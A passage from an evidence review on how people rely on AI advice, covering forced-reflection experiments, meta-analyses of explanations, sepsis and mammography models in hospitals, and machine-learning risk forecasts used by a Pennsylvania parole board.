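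When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who saw its advice right away gave the same answer as the AI 64% of the time. Forced reflection reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct answers on those meals from 8% to 27%. People without AI were right on 49% of the same meals, so much of the over-reliance remained. The three designs did not differ detectably, so it is unclear whether the delay or the commitment mattered more.

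Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with forced reflection and 56% without it. People must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. Since it was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the reported averages imply how much worse:

accuracy with right advice = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy with wrong advice) / 0.75

| | Advice shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72% | 67% |
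| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Overall accuracy | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection made reliance more selective, because acceptance of wrong advice fell by 16 points and acceptance of right advice by only about 5, but it also increased under-reliance. Accuracy rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell by about 5 when it was right, so the two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time (19 / (19 + 5)). If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, forced reflection would lower their overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. These rough estimates show why a fall in over-reliance is not enough to justify forced reflection.

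People rated the forced-reflection designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Forced reflection mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking to choose the best replacement, and Buçinca and colleagues warn that it mainly benefits them. But when the AI was wrong, people who don't enjoy effortful thinking also became much better at spotting the right ingredient.

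Studies of clinicians have not clearly replicated the benefit of committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Everett's AI-second group and Kraft's reviewing scorers both committed first, but neither study measured whether this reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Committing first did not protect Khanna's medical students from wrong advice, and it would probably not help clinicians like those in Cabitza's simulations, who already relied on the AI too little. In Green and Chen's experiment on predicting reoffending, the people who forecast first did best, but they were lay people.

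Confidence scores may suit sceptical experts better than forced reflection. In Zhang's experiment, they increased reliance on confident predictions without much reducing reliance on the others. A hospital could combine the two methods by requiring reflection only when a calibrated score falls below about 80%, where Buçinca's figures suggest it starts to help. None of these experiments tested that combination, and it would probably fail if people also get the model's low-confidence cases wrong, as in Zhang's task.

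## Meta-analyses and systematic reviews

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A systematic review searches the literature by fixed rules, and sometimes only describes or counts what the studies found. Counts of studies on explanations look encouraging, but the best pooled estimate of what explanations add is close to zero.

### The average effect of an explanation

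That estimate comes from Haag, who combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants did tasks with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether a mushroom was edible or a hotel review was fake. Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice could make the explanations look better than they were. This could have happened in the melanoma and fetal-age experiments.

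Haag compared results across tasks using the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.09 is about 1.4 points, or one extra correct decision in roughly 75.

People who saw advice with an explanation did better than people without advice by 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), or about 8 points on the same assumption. They did better than people who saw only the advice by just 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the advice itself. The second comparison covered 7,706 participants, and leaving out any single result hardly changed the estimate.

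Even the overall gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were unclear assignment of participants to groups and the removal of participants afterwards. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

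This pattern is suggestive, but only four of the 33 studies were at high risk. The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which includes a gain of 0.09. Haag also rated studies as low-risk if their only problem was the lack of a published analysis plan, so selective reporting could still have affected their results. The evidence suggests that explanations improve accuracy on such tasks by between zero and about two percentage points on average.

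The effect on accuracy was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of feature attributions was statistically significant, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so a designer cannot conclude that they are useless or that feature attributions are the best choice.

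All these figures measure accuracy, which Haag notes does not capture whether trust is calibrated. In one of the included experiments, people choosing insulin doses relied on the model more when they saw explanations, but their accuracy did not change significantly. In another, people deciding whether mushrooms were safe to eat became more accurate with explanations and calibrated their trust better. The pooled figure includes both results but can't show how often each pattern occurs.

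### Why counts of positive studies look better

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. For explicitly measured outcomes, they counted how many results went in each direction.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
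|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

About two thirds of the studies that measured decisions found an improvement. This is compatible with an effect of only 0.09, because a count doesn't reflect how large each effect is or how many people each study tested. Suppose eight studies with 10 clinicians each find that explanations raise accuracy by 4 points, and two studies with 100 clinicians each find that they lower it by 1 point. Then 80% of the studies are positive, but the average gain per clinician is only 0.4 points. Counting can also understate a real benefit, if reviewers record it as "no effect" because each study was too small to detect it.

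The number of positive studies also depends on which comparisons the reviewers accept. Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with unaided clinicians as well as with clinicians who saw only a prediction. One of their positive examples is a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, whose accuracy was 82.5% without a model, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. They counted this study in favor of explanations, although almost all of the gain came from the prediction and the heat map's contribution was not statistically significant.

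Clinicians reading scans might still benefit more from explanations than Haag's mostly non-medical participants did, but the imaging studies are too weak to establish this. About two thirds of them (33 of 51) had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as being at high risk of bias. They gave that rating to every study with fewer than ten clinicians, which is rather harsh, since a small sample makes a result imprecise but doesn't necessarily bias it. They were lenient about the order of conditions, since their eight low-risk studies include the breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, in which every clinician saw the conditions in the same order. The neurosurgeons also worked through their three conditions in sequence.

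The last row of the table, which covers only six studies, is the most relevant to over-reliance. Both positive results came from explanations designed to counter automation bias, for example by presenting contrasting arguments. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Ordinary explanations may therefore please clinicians and raise their trust without protecting patients from the model's errors.

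### Whether more trust is better

The table counts higher trust as a positive result, which is correct only if clinicians trusted the model too little before. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviews ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. In five, explanations increased trust. In two, they increased or decreased it, depending on factors such as how complex and coherent the explanation was. The other three found no effect or were inconclusive. None of the ten assessed how much trust was warranted.

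The ten studies are also weak evidence that explanations increase trust. Rosenbacke rated every one at moderate or moderate-to-high risk of bias. One of the five positive studies surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust them. This is a correlation between two opinions, and physicians who already like a system may rate it highly on both explainability and trust.

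The studies with mixed results are more informative. In one, 41 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe chemotherapy were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect ones. In an earlier study by the same team, clinicians thought aloud as they worked. Some skipped the explanations because they were long, repetitive or slowed the decision down, while others looked to them for confirmation of what they already believed.

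Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-reports and 17 observed behaviour, but only six measured calibration, such as how often clinicians trusted the model appropriately. The literature therefore contains far more evidence about whether clinicians say they trust a model than about whether they follow it at the right times.

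Strong and colleagues found that some clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations and made worse diagnoses, while others dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the model. In some studies, clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw the model make a mistake, even though it was performing as well as expected.

Of the 140 studies, 53 included explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, they made the output easier to interpret and improved diagnoses. In 22, the format mattered, because some formats added mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the model too much. These counts total 60, so at least seven studies must have reported both benefits and problems.

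Of the 140 studies, 121 (86%) reported positive results. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this percentage as an estimate of effectiveness, because the outcomes range from diagnostic accuracy to time saved and user acceptance. Most comparisons were also between clinicians with and without AI, so the figure shows little about the effects of explanations.

### People with AI against the better of the two

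People using a model may do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, so both comparisons matter. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (effect size 0.23, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

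The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

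Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. This is plausible and would explain why a radiologist might gain from a model less accurate than they are.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to the results, but their advice that researchers put less effort into them goes further than the evidence allows. They compared experiments that showed explanations with other experiments that did not, and these could differ in many other ways, so a benefit as small as 0.09 would be hard to detect. Haag's comparison of groups within the same experiment is a better test.

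Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since automated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, which uses AI agents to find studies and extract the data, and covers only generative AI. As of October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone.

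Unlike the earlier analysis, the update found larger gains over unaided people when the AI provided an explanation. This could be because generative models write persuasive explanations, which raise people's scores when the model is better than they are. But the finding is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have used better models or easier tasks. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, though a second AI checked more.

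In hospitals and courts, comparing people who use AI with unaided people is often more practical than comparing them with the AI alone, because a physician or judge has to make the decision anyway. The comparison with the AI alone is still useful because it shows how much accuracy people lose by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice.

### What pooling cannot settle

Haag's average combines tasks as different as identifying wild bees, finding rotten strawberries and predicting product sales. Even medical studies alone are hard to pool. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* has "meta-analysis" in its subtitle but does not pool effects, because the clinical tasks, data types and outcome measures varied too much.

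Only four of Haag's 27 articles involved predicting what defendants would do, and Haag's descriptions of them mention no judges or parole board members. The four do not include the experiments by Green and Chen or by Ibrahim and colleagues. Those experiments would not have fitted easily because their participants estimated probabilities, and Haag needed answers that could be scored as right or wrong. Only one article, on neurology, clearly tested medical professionals. The pooled figure is therefore mainly evidence about lay people doing unfamiliar tasks, and it gives a hospital or court reason to expect little from explanations until a test with its own staff shows otherwise.

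The average effect also depends on how often the model was wrong, which researchers set when they choose the cases. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 5 points when the advice is right and lowers it by 5 points when the advice is wrong. In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, the explanation appears to have no effect. If only a fifth is wrong, the same explanation raises accuracy by 3 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5). Pooling the two experiments gives a gain of about 1.5 points, which matches neither result. An explanation that everyone ignored would also show no effect in the first experiment, even though it would mislead nobody.

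Haag could not test whether the benefit of explanations depended on the model's accuracy, partly because many studies did not report the necessary data. A more useful meta-analysis would pool the effects of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. A hospital could then calculate a break-even accuracy, as in the experiment with medical students, and compare it with its own model's accuracy.

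## Diagnostic and warning models in use in hospitals

People in an experiment judge one case after another, usually with no other work to do and no patient at risk from a mistake. A hospital clinician may receive a prediction while looking after several other patients, and a wrong decision can harm the patient and lead to a lawsuit. Studies of models in use observe clinicians under these pressures, but they usually don't record what the clinician would have decided without the model, so researchers have to infer reliance from how clinicians respond and what happens to patients.

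### Epic's sepsis warnings

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so many hospitals use software that repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic, a medical records company, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which is close to a weighted sum, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept it proprietary.

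In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. It flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about 88% of the patients it flagged did not have the condition. It correctly flagged 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

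Epic had reported much better results. One of the researchers accepts in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Results also vary between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the model's first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

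The model performed worst before clinicians suspected sepsis, when they most needed a warning. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that it identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a clinician's own suspicion. Clinicians could then count that suspicion twice, as Agarwal and colleagues described in radiologists.

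The Michigan study tested the model against patients' records and did not measure how clinicians responded. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. If the alerts there were as poor as in Michigan, ignoring most of them did little harm, so the low rate may not show under-reliance. But staff who have learned to ignore alerts may also ignore the few useful ones. The figure is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a nurse may check on a patient without clicking on the alert.

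Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. The new version combines many decision trees, so unlike the original, it would not be easy to follow even if Epic published it.

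Greater accuracy did not solve the problem of false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. That threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A physician who moved between the two would have to relearn what a score of 30 meant, and could otherwise trust the score far too much or too little.

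### Clinicians' responses to TREWS

Clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals responded much more often to a different sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied its use across 469,419 patient visits over two years. After an alert, a clinician could open the tool's analysis and record whether the patient had sepsis. Clinicians did this for 89% of flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours. Studies of earlier systems typically found that clinicians responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

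| | Epic's first version, Michigan | TREWS, five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Stays or visits flagged | 18% | 6.7% |
| Patients with sepsis who were flagged | 33% | 82% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 25% |
| Flagged patients whom clinicians evaluated in the tool | Not measured | 89% |

The two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different patients, so their results can't be compared directly. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and intensive-care physicians who helped design it. It also notes that the systems differed in training data, prediction targets and institutional support, so no single cause explains the difference in results.

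Clinicians accepted TREWS alerts selectively. Among the patients they evaluated, they confirmed sepsis in 71% of those who met the researchers' criteria for it. The published totals imply that they also confirmed it in about 25% of those who did not. This gap is much wider than most laboratory studies find between acceptance of right and wrong advice. But the clinicians could examine the patients themselves, and may have recognised many of these cases without the alert.

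They also dismissed alerts for roughly 2,200 patients who did meet the criteria. Some of these dismissals were probably under-reliance, but clinicians had to say whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients may have developed it later. Almost half of the alerts that clinicians confirmed were for patients who never met the criteria. That could be over-reliance, or clinicians may have noticed signs that the criteria missed.

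Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours received an antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than the rest, after adjustment for differences including recorded symptoms and severity. This does not show that the alert saved 1.85 hours, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians to confirm it. Suppose one patient arrives with a high fever and very low blood pressure, and the clinician immediately suspects sepsis, confirms the alert and orders antibiotics. A second patient has vague symptoms, so the clinician dismisses the alert and orders antibiotics only when the patient gets worse. Confirmation would be associated with faster treatment even if the alert influenced neither decision. The adjustment cannot fully remove this problem, because records do not contain everything a clinician notices.

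A fairer comparison is between patients whose alert a clinician evaluated within three hours, whatever the clinician concluded, and patients whose alert nobody evaluated in that time. The difference was 1.12 hours. A clinician can open an alert without believing that the patient has sepsis, but one who is too busy to open it may also be slow to order drugs.

A randomised trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, provides better evidence that sepsis alerts speed up treatment. With machine-learning alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This result supports using alerts but does not show whether clinicians followed the correct ones.

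Workload and familiarity seem to have affected how clinicians used TREWS. They were less likely to promptly evaluate an alert after a day with many alerts, and more likely to dismiss a correct one in the evening or at night. Those who had recently used the tool were 22% more likely to evaluate an alert in time, and dismissed fewer correct ones. Using TREWS may have built their trust, or clinicians who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it.

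Clinicians also dismissed correct alerts more often when the patient lacked typical symptoms of sepsis. This was reasonable, because most alerts were false and these patients showed little sign of sepsis. But correct alerts are most useful for these patients, because clinicians are least likely to suspect sepsis in them without an alert.

### Mammography screening that depends on the model

Each clinician decides whether to respond to a sepsis alert, but Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) made reliance on a model part of the screening routine. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, a model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored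 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. They focus on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not find and that are discovered before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines their results with the detection figures that Sánchez gives from an earlier analysis of the trial.

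| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference in interval cancers, 82 with AI and 93 without, could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. The evidence that AI support increased the number of cancers found at screening is much stronger, though some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast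 cancer.

MASAI is good evidence for the view of Ghassemi and her colleagues that hospitals should test opaque models thoroughly instead of trying to explain them. The screening worked well without radiologists needing to know how the model calculated a score. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, which also limited how much depended on the score.

The trial is less informative about how individual radiologists relied on the model, because its outcomes do not show how often they accepted correct marks or dismissed false ones. The marks are a simple explanation of where the model found something suspicious, but the trial cannot separate their effect from that of the scores because the other group had no AI.

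A low score could also make the only reader less careful. In a retrospective comparison of two versions of the software, the version that MASAI used gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, so most of them would have gone to a single reader. Sánchez cites a small laboratory study in which readers found far fewer of the cancers an AI had missed when they used the AI than when they read unaided. If this also happened in MASAI, other benefits offset it, because interval cancers did not rise noticeably.

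Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided this risk by hiding the model's results from the two radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the model acted as a third reader and could send a mammogram to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design protects the radiologists' first judgement, but it lacks the reduction in readings that made MASAI attractive to understaffed hospitals.

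Many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening. They have good reason to trust the system tested in the MASAI trial, but the evidence does not necessarily apply to other systems. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancer detection. Updating the same system can also change how it behaves. The newer version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version.

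### When the model and the radiologist disagree

Radiologists must still decide what to do when a validated model's result contradicts their own reading. In a field study published in 2022, Sarah Lebovitz and two colleagues observed radiologists at a large American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast and lung cancer and to assess bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came with no explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

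Only the lung radiologists consistently used the AI's results in their final decisions. They worked to relate its findings to their own, for example by rechecking the images for what might explain a difference between them. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and mostly left the AI's results out of their decisions.

The tools could therefore still be useful despite their opacity, but using them well took extra work. An explanation might reduce that work if it pointed to something the radiologist could check. The departments differed in their tasks and tools, so the study cannot show that the lung radiologists' approach would have worked elsewhere.

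### Detection without AI after routine use

Over-reliance may also appear when the model is absent. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that may become cancer. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, using AI raised the share of patients in whom physicians found an adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced physicians found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the physicians would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

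The physicians may have come to depend on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign physicians to use AI, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have fallen for some other reason. Adjusting for recorded differences did not remove the association. The study also cannot show whether the fall was permanent, or whether the physicians lost skill or just paid less attention.

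Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection, using it could still be better for patients overall. If it raises detection by 9 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, average detection improves as long as physicians use it in more than 40% of colonoscopies (6 / (9 + 6)). This estimate is rough because it combines results from different countries, and patients at a clinic whose system had broken down would still be worse off. Hospitals could monitor for such a fall by regularly measuring detection without AI.

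### What clinicians say about trust

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 physicians and nurses for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. None fully understood how TREWS worked, and some wrongly thought that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians still used it, and they did not think that seeing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

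Clinicians said they trusted TREWS because they had watched how it behaved with different patients and because colleagues or department heads had recommended it. Some wanted to know how it had been validated, including whether the people in the tests resembled their own patients. TREWS could show which inputs had mattered most, but clinicians had little time to explore such features.

The designers had also made the alerts easy to check. TREWS sent an alert only after a patient showed signs of organ dysfunction, so the clinician could usually find something wrong at the bedside. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from advice they can verify, although here the evidence came from the patient and not from an explanation. The drawback is that the warning comes later. Clinicians said they would act before symptoms appeared if trials supported it, or if they had seen patients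 develop sepsis after someone dismissed an alert.

These interviews took place at one hospital where staff used TREWS heavily, so the findings may not apply to places where clinicians reject a model. The clinicians said that an alert could make them consider another diagnosis but would not "sway" them, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory evidence that advice readily changes diagnoses.

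Personal experience is also a poor guide to how often a model misses patients. Clinicians notice false alarms because each one interrupts them, and Albert Wu, who worked on the TREWS study, said in the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that false alarms "undermine confidence". When a model misses a patient, no alert appears, so the miss may go unnoticed. This could help explain how Epic's first version stayed in use while missing two thirds of the cases at Michigan. Clinicians need their hospital to count misses as well as false alarms if they are to have a reliable track record for the model.

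People who work in cancer care gave similar reasons for trusting AI. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 health professionals and one medical AI developer. The interviewees cited experience with the tools, scientific evidence, certification and testing in their own workplace. Some wanted an explanation of what information a model had used, especially if it predicted a patient's future. Others felt less need for this with images, because they could look at the same image themselves.

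A few had seen colleagues accept AI results instead of checking them. Some described early nervousness about using the AI and later unease about examinations it had not reviewed. This resembles the dependence that might explain the Polish results. Local testing also missed a problem at one hospital, where a validated product then produced too many false positives in practice.

Clinicians at a Danish online mental health clinic gave explanations a larger role. In Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues' *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), psychologists said it helped to see how uncertain a prediction was and which questionnaire answers counted for and against it. This information may be more valuable to psychologists screening questionnaires because they have no scan to inspect. However, they were trying the model on invented patient records, and the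 interviewers asked specifically about explanations. The psychologists would trust the model only for low-risk screening, and they too wanted continuing evidence of its performance.

Legal responsibility could make clinicians more or less willing to follow a model. Most of the people whom Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed accepted that they, not the AI, would answer for a wrong result. Sánchez points out that a clinician might be liable either for following incorrect advice or for rejecting correct advice. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. It remains untested whether fear of liability makes clinicians follow models more, follow them less or order extra tests.

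### The missing test of explanations

None of these deployments tested whether explanations improve reliance in routine care. TREWS gave all its users context for its alerts. Henry, Adams and colleagues suggest that this context may have encouraged clinicians to respond, but they had no comparison group that received alerts without it. The interviews recorded what clinicians believe about explanations but did not measure how explanations change their decisions. According to a review that Sánchez cites, prospective studies are also scarce in the care of high-risk pregnancies, where researchers have developed explainable models.

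The main gap in the hospital evidence is how explanations affect clinicians' responses to alerts in practice. The effects found in laboratory studies could be weaker or stronger in hospitals, because busy clinicians may never open an explanation, or may use it as a quick reason to agree. A hospital that already has a warning model could test this by randomly assigning some wards to receive alerts with explanations and others the same alerts without them.

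## Risk forecasts in parole and prison release

Some risk forecasts for a parole board in Pennsylvania arrived too late for the board to see them. Those cases let researchers see roughly what the board would have done without a forecast, which researchers who study hospital alerts rarely know about clinicians.

### The Pennsylvania forecasts

*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism* (Berk, 2016) evaluated forecasts that Berk's own team had built for the board. The project began after people on parole killed two police officers. A random forest predicted whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a nonviolent crime, or not arrested. Board members saw the prediction and a label rating its reliability as low, medium or high, but no reasons for the prediction.

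The reliability label was based on the votes of the trees in the forest. A value above 0.5 was labeled high, 0.4 to 0.5 medium, and anything lower low. The value appears to have been the winning outcome's share of the votes. If so, a forecast of violence backed by only 51% of the trees would have been labeled high. The label measured how much the trees agreed and, unlike a calibrated confidence score, did not show how often such forecasts came true.

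Berk expected the board to release fewer people with a reliable forecast of violence and to ignore unreliable forecasts.

### Forecasts that arrived too late

The team phased in the forecasts between July and December 2012. Some were not ready by the hearing, but the team produced them afterward, so Berk knew what the board would have seen. This allows a comparison between prisoners whose forecasts the board saw and prisoners with the same forecast and label whose forecasts it did not see.

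Among 14,283 prisoners at their first parole hearing, the board released 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one. The forecasts may not have caused this difference, because chance alone did not determine which ones were late. Staff gave priority to prisoners serving time for a violent offence, whose files carried a violence flag. In Berk's full data, 54% of prisoners with a forecast had the flag, compared with 34% of those without.

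The board paroled 52% of people with a violent conviction and 62% of the others. A group whose share of people with a violent conviction was 20 percentage points higher would therefore have a release rate about 2 points lower (0.20 × 10), even if nobody read the forecasts. That is half of the observed difference. The groups were similar in most other respects, although prisoners with forecasts had fewer prior convictions on average (3.8 compared with 5.3).

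Berk dealt with the imbalance by reporting flagged and unflagged prisoners separately. The table shows the share released.

| Forecast | Reliability | No flag, forecast late | No flag, forecast seen | Flag, forecast late | Flag, forecast seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent arrest | High | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Violent arrest | Medium | 55% | 51% | 61% | 43% |
| Violent arrest | Low | 59% | 64% | 60% | 57% |
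| Other arrest | High | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Other arrest | Medium | 59% | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Other arrest | Low | 65% | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| No arrest | High | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| No arrest | Medium | 70% | 69% | 56% | 61% |
| No arrest | Low | 71% | 73% | 54% | 58% |

For unflagged prisoners, the response to forecasts of violence appears to have depended on how reliable the forecast was. Seeing the forecast was associated with a 15-point drop in release when reliability was high, a 4-point drop when it was medium and a 5-point rise when it was low.

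Flagged prisoners do not fit this pattern. A high-reliability forecast of violence made almost no difference, perhaps because the board already refused 60% of these people. The large drop of 18 points came with medium-reliability forecasts. Low-reliability forecasts of violence had no clear effect in either group, so board members may have used the reliability label mainly to decide which warnings to ignore.

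The drops could also be partly due to chance. Berk did not report how many people were in each cell of the table, and the significance tests compared the three forecasts with one another, not forecasts that arrived late with forecasts the board saw. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the 15-point drop if each group had 200 people, but with 50 in each, it would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight.

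Even a real drop would show only that the board relied on forecasts with a better label. That reliance would be appropriate if those forecasts were also right more often, but Berk did not report their accuracy by label.

### Why the overall pattern barely changed

Even before the board saw the forecasts, its decisions partly matched them. Among unflagged prisoners with late, high-reliability forecasts, it released 70% of those forecast to stay out of trouble and just over half of the rest. Berk therefore found no evidence that the forecasts had changed the overall pattern of release.

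The overlap is unsurprising because the random forest drew on much of the same information that board members already had. They had several risk tools, including the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, and a file describing each prisoner's record and behaviour in prison. State law also required members to use their own discretion, so the forecasts could only supplement the file. When Berk trained a model to predict the board's decisions, it was about 70% accurate with or without the forecasts as inputs.

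This does not rule out an effect on a small group. A board that changed its decisions only for unflagged prisoners with reliable forecasts of violence would hardly alter its overall release rate.

Berk also tried to estimate how many decisions would have changed if forecasts had been available in the 5,153 hearings without them. A model trained on hearings with forecasts predicted that the board would have refused 17% of the people it released and released 48% of the people it refused. Berk warned against taking these figures literally, but inferred that many decisions might have been different.

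That inference is weak. The projected reversals cover about 29% of the decisions (0.62 × 17% + 0.38 × 48%). A model that predicts the board's decisions correctly 70% of the time would disagree with about 30% of them even if the forecasts had changed nothing. The projection also implies a release rate of about 70%, but the board released 58% of the people whose forecasts it saw.

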